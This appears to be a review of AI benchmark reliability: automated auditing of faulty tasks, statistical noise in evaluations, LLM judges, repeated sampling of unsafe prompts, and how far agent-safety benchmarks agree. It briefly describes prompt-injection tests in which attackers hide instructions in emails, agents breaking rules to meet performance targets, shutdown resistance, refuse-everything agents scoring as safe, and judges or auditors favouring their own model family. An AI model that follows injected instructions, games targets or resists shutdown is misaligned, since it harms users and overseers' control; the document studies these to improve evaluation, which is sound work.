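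Then an auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, examines the tasks one at a time, starting afresh for each. It compares the task's files with a written standard and reports any faults, with evidence and a suggested fix. In static mode it reads only the task. In trajectory mode it also reads records of agents' attempts at the task and their test results.

The auditor sorts faults into three classes.

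A task's instructions can leave out information the agent needs. One task in Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents that work through a command line, asks for a virtual computer that other programs can control by sending keystrokes. The task's test checks for the connection at one exact file path, which the instructions don't give.

**Environment** defects occur when the files, tools or other resources don't fit the task. Another Terminal-Bench 2 task depended on a live YouTube video, which could have disappeared. The benchmark's maintainers later proposed including the video with the task.

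In an **evaluation** error, the grader rejects correct answers, accepts wrong ones or uses a wrong answer key. One question in MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key gives a royal palace, but Fra Angelico painted it for a convent in Florence.

The auditor also rates each fault's severity from 0 to 2. To do this, the auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five competent people in the field and asks whether most of them would produce something the grader accepts. The score is 0 if they would, or if they would fail only because the work is hard. It is 1 (minor) if an expert could fill the gap with some effort, but some experts would choose another reasonable reading and fail. It is 2 (major) if expertise cannot overcome the fault, for example because information is missing or a test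 checks for the wrong thing.

### What the agent found

The benchmarks came from the announcements of five recent models and from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning event. Wang and colleagues left out tests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. These are the results in static mode:

| Field | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
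| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval and search | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

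Mathematics does best, probably because most of its tasks have a single numerical answer and need no special software. Its faults are mostly in the instructions, while those in safety and retrieval are mostly in the evaluation, because the answers are more open-ended and many of the graders are language models.

The benchmarks whose scores people usually see seem to have a lower rate of major faults than the overall 25.7%. The team audited at most a few hundred tasks from most benchmarks, so an obscure benchmark can count as much as a famous one in the overall rate. The published counts include 11 well-known benchmarks that AI companies use to present their models, such as SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam and OSWorld-Verified. Of their 3,151 audited tasks, 442 (14.0%) have a major fault. The rate varies widely among them. The auditor found no major faults in 114 tasks from τ²-bench,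 but 44 in the 108 tasks of Toolathlon, a test of agents that use many tools.

The 42.2% for safety needs even more care, because it includes two entries that are not sets of safety questions for a model. BenchmarkCards is a set of standardised descriptions of benchmarks, and BenchRisk assesses how benchmarks can fail. In BenchmarkCards, 197 of 200 items had a major fault, compared with 8 of 110 tasks in OS-Harm, which tests whether agents that operate a computer do harmful things. Leaving out BenchmarkCards and BenchRisk lowers the safety figure to about 38%, which is still far above the figure for mathematics.

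### How often the auditor is right

Reviewers checked a sample of the auditor's static-mode findings. They fully agreed with 73% of 56 major faults and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 30 minor faults, the figures were 63% and 83%. (An appendix gives 54 major faults, but no whole number out of 54 rounds to 73%.) Because the sample is small, the true rate of full agreement on major faults could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. The reviewers were also judging explanations the auditor had written, and it may be easier to accept a plausible explanation than to find the fault independently.

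The sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. None was a safety or medical benchmark, so humans checked none of the faults reported in the two fields that had the most. The auditor's standard is also hardest to apply to safety tests. Wang and colleagues excluded creative writing because its quality is a matter of opinion, but people also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. If five experts would split three to two on whether to answer a question about medication, the auditor may report a major fault. That criticism is fair if the test treats one answer as obviously right, but the problem differs from a factual error, such as an answer key that names the wrong building in a painting.

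The audit's results may also depend on which model does the auditing. Claude has been trained to answer some requests and refuse others, so it might mark a task as faulty when the answer key disagrees with that training. If researchers then removed those tasks, the remaining test could favour Claude over other model families. Auditing the same safety tasks with models from several developers would show whether this happens.

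Agreement with reported faults also doesn't measure how many faults the auditor missed. Terminal-Bench 2 offers some evidence on this, because its maintainers independently proposed repairs for 21 separate faults. In trajectory mode, the auditor found 14 of them exactly and three in part. It also reported major faults in seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed, and reviewers fully agreed with eight of the 11 findings on those tasks.

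On SWE-bench Verified, the static audit reported major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor faults in another 36, for a total of 57. OpenAI's engineers found about 82 flawed tasks among just the 138 they read, so the agent that ran the static audit must have missed at least 25. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent reported major faults in only 85 of the 731 tasks and minor faults in another 142. Together these make up 31% of the tasks, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. The agent and the engineers may disagree more about how serious a fault is than about whether there is one.

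The two modes of the audit also disagree. On benchmarks audited both ways, on average only 53% of the tasks rated major in trajectory mode were also rated major in static mode. Some disagreement is expected, since the records of agents' attempts can expose faults that can't be seen in the files. Still, a task's rating depends heavily on how the audit was done.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used a simpler method. Their system, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment in a single prompt, and asks it to find contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. One task's instructions specified a different data file from the one in the reference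 solution. Another task asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader checked for drug names.

For a more independent test, Tu and colleagues used 50 biology tasks from BIXBench in which experts had already corrected 24 faults. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. The five-model audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings for a person to sort through. Some of the extra findings were useful. For example, all five models noticed that one task's reference solution dropped two samples, a step that was not in the instructions and that the experts had not marked.

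When both used Claude Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 BIXBench faults and BenchGuard found 13. Both found ten of the 12 in ScienceAgentBench. Auto Benchmark Audit's agent costs roughly $0.60 per task with Opus 4.7, compared with about $0.12 for BenchGuard with Opus 4.6. Auditing a 500-task benchmark with the agent would still cost a few hundred dollars, much less than paying six engineers per problem.

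### What happens to scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues report that removing flagged tasks raises average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the paper's chart of score changes uses that unit, and they appear to reflect removing tasks with minor faults as well as major ones. Removing only the tasks with major faults raises the leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also removing those with minor faults raises it to 90.8%.

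Removing any group of tasks raises a model's score if the model did worse on that group than on the rest, so a higher score is not evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. For example, a model might solve 75 of 100 tasks and fail 12 of the 15 that are later removed. Its score then rises from 75% to 84.7% (72 of 85), whether those 15 tasks were broken or just difficult.

This is a particular concern in trajectory mode, which supplied the flags for these calculations, because the auditor can see that an agent failed and may flag the task to excuse the failure. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the flags with the agents' results. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged about as many passed tasks as static mode did, or more. If the auditor were only relabelling agents' failures as faulty tasks, its extra flags should have fallen almost entirely on failed tasks.

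That rules out the crudest form of the problem, but the auditor could still be more likely to flag difficult tasks than easy ones. The test also doesn't compare removing the flagged tasks with removing unflagged tasks of equal difficulty. Both would raise average scores by about the same amount, so the comparison would be most useful for rankings. If removing the flagged tasks reordered the models much more, the faults would be a more likely cause.

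Removing the faults changes the rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems keep their places, but one system rises eight places and another falls eight. Those two were originally only two percentage points apart, so small changes in score were enough to move them. Removing only the major faults leaves most of the top 15 within two places of their original ranks.

On Terminal-Bench 2, two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6, ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA, scored 81.8% and 74.7%. Without the tasks that the auditor considered flawed, they score 88.2% and 88.4%, so the seven-point gap came entirely from those tasks. ForgeCode may have been better at guessing what unclear tasks required, or better at difficult tasks in general, but the scores alone can't show which.

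Repairing the tasks and rerunning the models would separate these explanations, since a model that failed only because of a fault should then pass. ScienceAgentBench provides some evidence of this kind. Tu and colleagues report that correcting the benchmark raised scores for some model settings and lowered them for others.

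## Repeated runs: how much of a difference between models is noise

Even on a benchmark with no faulty tasks, the better of two models can score lower by luck. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

Luck can affect which of two models scores higher on a test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this luck into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, which are a sample of those that could have been asked. A different sample might have favoured the other model. Prediction noise arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces prediction noise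 but not data noise, because the questions stay the same.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out formulas that researchers still use. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's measured score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, then

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

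A model that scores 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's score on an unlimited supply of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 74%.

This assumes that the questions are a random sample from the larger supply. Benchmark authors seldom sample at random, so the real uncertainty about performance beyond the test is probably larger.

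The formula also treats every question as separate evidence. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in one language will probably fail it in others too. Miller corrects for such clusters of related questions:

SE (clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s̄*))

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub> are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score on the whole test, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

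In results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the test's 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. It hardly changed on RACE-H, a reading test with only about three questions per passage.

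*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to understate the uncertainty badly when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, so small tests need different methods. In the extreme case, when a model gets all of 20 questions right, the formulas give a standard error of zero, although a model that is right 86% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts.

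### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 73% on the same 500 questions. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²) = √(2.05² + 1.99²) = 2.9 points

Two equally good models would then differ by 3 points or more about 30% of the time, so the gap is not significant by the usual 5% standard.

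But models tend to find the same questions hard. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the difference between the models on each question:

SE (paired) = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*ρ* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>)

*ρ* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If *ρ* is 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the same 3-point gap is significant.

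The table illustrates the correlation with question counts. B always gets 15 more questions right than A, but the number of questions on which the models disagree varies.

| Correlation | Only A is right | Only B is right | Standard error | 95% range for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 95 | about 110 | 2.9 points | −2.6 to 8.6 |
| 0.5 | about 44 | about 59 | 2.0 points | −1.0 to 7.0 |
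| 0.8 | about 13 | about 28 | 1.3 points | 0.5 to 5.5 |

Wang measured the paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 for two models of similar accuracy. So with one answer per question, B's 3-point lead would usually not be significant.

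A correlation of 0.8 is more realistic when researchers average several answers to each question. With single answers, even two runs of the same model differ on many questions, which limits how closely the results of any two models can match.

Someone who knows only the totals can't tell which row of the table applies, so developers need to publish the score on each question, or at least the paired standard error. Miller recommends reporting the difference between the models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Wang wants leaderboards to release results for each question, as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench already do, ideally with several answers per question. This doesn't have to reveal a private test, because a list of question numbers marked right or wrong is enough.

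The size of a gap can also mislead when the tests differ in length. Miller imagines a model called Galleon that beats another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on MATH but loses by 3.1 on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, even though it is the smallest of the three gaps, because MATH has 5,000 questions, HumanEval has 164, and the questions in MGSM come in clusters.

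### How many questions and answers a test needs

Researchers can work out in advance how large a test has to be. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent questions required is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the difference to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. For a 3-point difference, Miller arrives at 969 questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

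That calculation assumes a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5, so *V* should be 1/12, not the printed 1/9. The corrected answer is 727 questions.

More importantly, the example assumes no prediction noise, as if researchers knew each model's exact chance of getting each question right. If each model instead gives one sampled answer per question and the other assumptions stay the same, *V* rises to 5/12 and the test needs about 3,600 questions, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

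Asking each question several times reduces noise, but only up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to ten on a 198-question test lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. Further answers help little, because most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval. For a typical pair of models, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant if researchers ignore the pairing and take one answer per question. With the same models and questions, a paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

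### Ten runs of the same agent

Agents make many choices in a row, so small differences can build up. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is more than two runs would typically differ. The standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically fall from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

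With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. A developer who made a useless change and ran each version once could therefore report a 3-point improvement by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement on these tasks, the developer would need about nine runs of each version. The result would still apply only to these 500 tasks, because the standard deviation between runs doesn't measure how much scores would vary with a different set of tasks.

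The runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, in some cases more than before, although that setting should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can change a word, and attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures, which is why Miller had warned against doing it to reduce noise. One model, DeepSWE, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness.

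Repeated runs also show which tasks an agent can do reliably and which it can do only sometimes. The metric pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5 is the chance that all five do.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE in the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

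A programmer who can check the work and try again may care most about pass@5. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised should look at pass^5, which for DeepSWE is less than half the usual score.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, similarly warns about reporting the best run. Claude Opus and Qwen models both reached 0.80 in their best of three runs, but Qwen's results varied so much that its best run was a poor predictor of its next. Results varied most on tasks involving several applications, probably because these gave the agent more chances to make an early mistake.

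*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the spread found on SWE-bench Verified may not hold for other tests, so researchers need to measure it on their own tasks. It also describes a single run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, but by 0.300 on one of them. Reporting a result for each task shows when a lead is this uneven.

### Prompts, harnesses and computing resources

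Rerunning a test with identical settings shows how much the score varies by chance, but not how much it would change under different settings. That change can be larger than the chance variation.

The harness had the largest effect in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent, a minimal harness the team wrote, but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32 points in nano-agent and half a point in R2E-Gym. Ten runs in just one harness would have measured the gap there precisely, but the result would not have described the models in general. Because scores depend on the harness, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of a model and an agent tool.

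The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) alters test prompts with typos, padding and paraphrases that leave the correct answer unchanged, and finds that adding more alterations of one kind makes models do worse. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which uses synonyms and changes of sentence structure, cites a 2024 evaluation in which paraphrasing the instructions was enough to reverse the ranking of some models. A team that gives every model the same prompt treats them equally but tests only one of many reasonable wordings. Averaging scores over several wordings would reduce this source of noise.

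A limit on reasoning tokens can affect a model's score more than anything else does, as it did in Verma's GSM8K experiment, where the small model usually ran out of tokens before it could answer.

Computing resources are easier to overlook. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on resources such as memory (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with a strict limit at the recommended amount.

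The difference had two causes. With the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the system shut down a container that briefly used too much memory. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut these errors to 2.1% but made little difference to the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources let the agent use methods it couldn't use before.

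The memory limit could affect comparisons between model families. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software packages, which uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A generous memory limit helps the models that install packages.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set new limits on time, processing power and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

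A 3-point threshold is still too lenient for a single run of a small test. Terminal-Bench, for example, has fewer than 100 tasks in the version described in its 2026 paper. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 4 to 5 points for scores between 50% and 80%, so one model would have to lead by 8 to 10 points for the gap to be significant.

### The choice of judge

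When a language model grades the answers, its errors add to the noise. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studied this with SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models where no suitable benchmark exists. One model, the auditor, plays a user and probes the model under test. A judge then rates the conversation from 0, a severe failure, to 4. The tool converts the average rating to a score out of 100.

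The team compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5. The smallest judge gave a pass or a low severity rating to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high-severity failures. The two largest local judges did so in about 10% of cases. When GPT-5 graded the same conversations again, it did so in 4%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than accuracy, since GPT-5 could also be wrong.

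A judge that is equally strict with every model has little effect on comparisons, because its strictness cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The auditor's effect is harder to correct for. The strongest auditor lowered the safety-trained models' scores into such a narrow range that the differences between them almost disappeared, so it is much less useful for ranking models than for finding failures.

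A judge's favouritism doesn't cancel out. Gautam and colleagues list "self-enhancement", a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, among the known biases of LLM judges. A judge might also favour answers from other models in its family, because they resemble its own. Gautam and colleagues couldn't measure this effect in their main local experiment, because the auditors, judges and models under test were all versions of Qwen3.5. Their case study compared Borealis and Gemma models, and the judge was again a Qwen model, so it belonged to neither side.

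If a judge gave models from its own family an undeserved 3 points, it would do so in every run, so more runs would only make the advantage look more certain. A better check is to save the answers and have judges from several developers grade all of them. If each judge ranks its own family higher than the other judges do, the ranking reflects the choice of judge as well as the quality of the answers.

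### Asking the same dangerous question many times

In safety tests, a rare failure can matter more than the average. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a certain prompt 0.5% of the time. A test that asks once will miss the problem 99.5% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 200 independent tries is

1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> = 0.63

or about 63%. It takes about 600 tries to have a 95% chance. Meanwhile, a service that receives the prompt 10,000 times a day would give about 50 unsafe answers a day.

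Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tried this on four models with about 90 prompts from *AIR-Bench 2024*. A shallow test collected three answers to each prompt at temperature zero, and a deep test collected 100. Broadwater's shorter paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports the same calibration results for the same four models, so the two papers are best treated as one experiment.

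In the shallow test, the small open models Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, which makes them look about equally safe. In the deep test, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deep test. Sometimes a model refused a prompt on one run and complied with the same prompt on another, which a single answer can't show.

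But repetition can't explain the whole change. Collecting more answers makes an average score more precise but doesn't tend to lower it. The shallow test gave 1 point for a safe answer, 0.5 for failing to refuse clearly, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent answer. With the same points, the deep test's labels give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. An average over 270 answers, three for each of 90 prompts, is unlikely to be off by ten points by chance. The two tests probably scored answers differently.

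The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were nonsense, which is a product flaw but poses little danger. Most of Gemma's were answers that hedged or changed the subject without explicitly refusing. The judge, GPT-4o mini, comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-OSS. Broadwater checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand, but a second judge from another developer would have made the comparison more convincing.

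The 63% calculation also assumes that the prompt being repeated can fail. Broadwater reports that in the shallow test, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs produced no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. If a 0.5% average failure rate comes from one prompt in 200 that always fails, repeating any one of the other 199 prompts 200 times will find nothing. A tester with a limited budget therefore has to divide it between new prompts and repeated tries. Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, which suggests using the rest of the budget for more prompts, unless very rare failures are the main concern.

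### How much ten runs settle

Gautam and colleagues measured how quickly safety scores settle with repetition. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law ten times for each model, then compared the scores from fewer runs with the ten-run score. For safety-trained models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run score for the same scenario by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. Scores settled faster for models whose refusal training the team had removed, and were within 2 points of the ten-run score after three runs.

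The 8.3-point gap between a single run and the ten-run average is good evidence against relying on a single run. The 0.9-point change from leaving that run out is much less informative, because the ten-run average already includes the other nine runs. Leaving out one run changes an average of ten by one-ninth of that run's distance from the average, and 8.3 / 9 is about 0.9. That ratio is the same however noisy the ten-run score is.

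A fairer measure of the noise is how much the ten-run score would vary across new sets of ten runs. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an average gap of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for a single run and a standard error of about 3.5 points for the average of ten. So the score for one scenario is accurate only to within several points. The average over all eight scenarios should be steadier, because some of the errors cancel out.

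Ten runs were still enough to support some of the team's conclusions. In the case study, which used 36 scenarios, Borealis scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma at the 4-billion-parameter size and 6.0 points higher at 27 billion. The overall scores of the two largest Borealis models had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points across runs, which gives each ten-run average a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.4-point gap between those two models could easily be noise.

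### Errors that repetition can't remove

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the errors that differ from run to run. Suppose a faulty grader lowers a model's score by 5 points in every run, and chance adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical total error for one run is √(5² + 1.5²) = 5.2 points. After 100 runs it is still 5.0 points, but the error bar has shrunk to about 0.3 points either way, so the true score lies far outside it.

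The faults that auditors found in answer keys and software tests are of this kind, because they affect every run in the same way.

Repeated runs can't make up for scenarios that are too narrow. Gautam and colleagues warn that in that case their safety-testing tool "will produce precise evidence about an incomplete construct". In their own results at 27 billion parameters, Borealis had fewer severe failures than Gemma overall, 15.3% against 22.8%, but 3.8 points more in the language category. A test with only language scenarios would have made Gemma look safer on that measure, however many times it was run.

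## Whether different tests rank model families the same way

Researchers check whether benchmarks agree by giving several of them to the same models and comparing the rankings. If one benchmark rated Claude safer than Grok, and a second benchmark built by other people did too, that would be evidence of convergent validity.

### How to measure agreement

The usual measure for two tests is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties,

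ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's tau uses the same scale but counts pairs of models. It is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Kendall's W covers three or more tests at once. It starts from each model's total of ranks across all *m* tests:

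W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If the tests agree, some models collect only low ranks and others only high ones, so the totals spread out and W approaches 1. Here is a made-up example with four models:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
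| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the order of A and B, so their ρ is 0.8 and their tau is 0.67. Test 3 has a ρ of −0.6 with Test 1 and −0.8 with Test 2. The average total is 7.5, so S is 9 and W is 12 × 9 / (9 × 60) = 0.2.

A W of 0.2 may look like weak agreement, but the average of the three correlations is −0.2. Without ties, the two numbers always have this relationship:

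average ρ = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1)

If the tests ranked model families at random, their rankings would have an average correlation of about zero, and W would be about 1/*m*, which is 0.33 for three tests and 0.25 for four.

### Twelve models on four agent-safety tests

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classified 40 benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026 that test whether agents behave safely. Most work in similar ways, with 34 placing the agent in a simple simulated setting and 26 giving it only a fixed set of tools. More worryingly, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refuses every task, or can't do any, gets a perfect score.

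The source of the danger varies more. It is the user in four benchmarks, something in the agent's surroundings in 13, and the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, in six. None of the 40 benchmarks focuses mainly on consistency, such as whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords the request.

Li and colleagues then ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, such as help with fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether the agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results.

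| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
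| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between rankings. That is below the 0.25 expected by chance and corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of rankings.

W would have had to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test multiplies W by *m*(*n* − 1), which is 40 here, and compares the result with 18.3, the chi-squared cut-off for 11 models. A W of 0.46 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28, so a study this small could miss a weak but real agreement, though these results show no sign of one.

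InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models had no failures in 50 cases and Grok came last with only one. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, both still below the value expected by chance. The AgentHarm ranking is also noisy, because each model attempted only 50 tasks.

### One property or several

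Li and colleagues consider the result consistent with the four tests measuring independent kinds of safety. This is plausible, because training a model to refuse a user's harmful requests may not teach it to ignore instructions hidden in an email, and neither skill has much to do with whether it cheats to meet a target. If the tests do measure independent kinds of safety, the low W is not due to a fault in any of them, and a buyer should choose the test closest to the intended use.

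But two of the four tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, measure the same risk, prompt injection, and their results contradict each other. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every injection succeeded in AgentDojo and none did in InjecAgent.

Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores show a real weakness, since capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. As support, they compare model rankings across AgentDojo's settings. The rankings in banking, Slack, travel and office work agree closely, with tau between 0.76 and 0.92. A fifth setting agrees less, at about 0.38, but only five models completed it. The close agreement shows that AgentDojo measures something consistently, but not what it measures, because the settings share a scoring method and a mistake in it would affect them all in the same way.

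One such mistake would be recording the scores the wrong way round. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct only if a high security score means that the attack failed. Results from another team make this worth checking. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, ran four of the same models on AgentDyn, a different prompt injection test:

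| Model | AgentDojo, as published | AgentDojo, reversed | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 76% | 24% | 8.0% |

AgentDyn ranks the four models in the opposite order to the published AgentDojo scores, so reversing those scores makes the two tests agree. This suggests that the published scores run the wrong way but doesn't prove it, because the tests use different attacks and the comparison covers only four models. The headline W of 0.10 depends on the direction of these scores. With AgentDojo reversed, W rises to about 0.56 after correcting for ties, which is significant, and Grok becomes the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. Anyone citing the 0.10 should first check the direction of the scores in the raw results.

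### Thirteen models on nine older tests

Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on nine existing safety benchmarks before introducing their own. They describe the results as inconsistent but don't calculate how far the benchmarks agree. For the eight benchmarks that count unsafe behaviour, their published scores give a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement between rankings, from 0 to 1) of 0.54, when chance would give 0.125. The average rank correlation between pairs of these benchmarks is about 0.47, so they agree moderately well.

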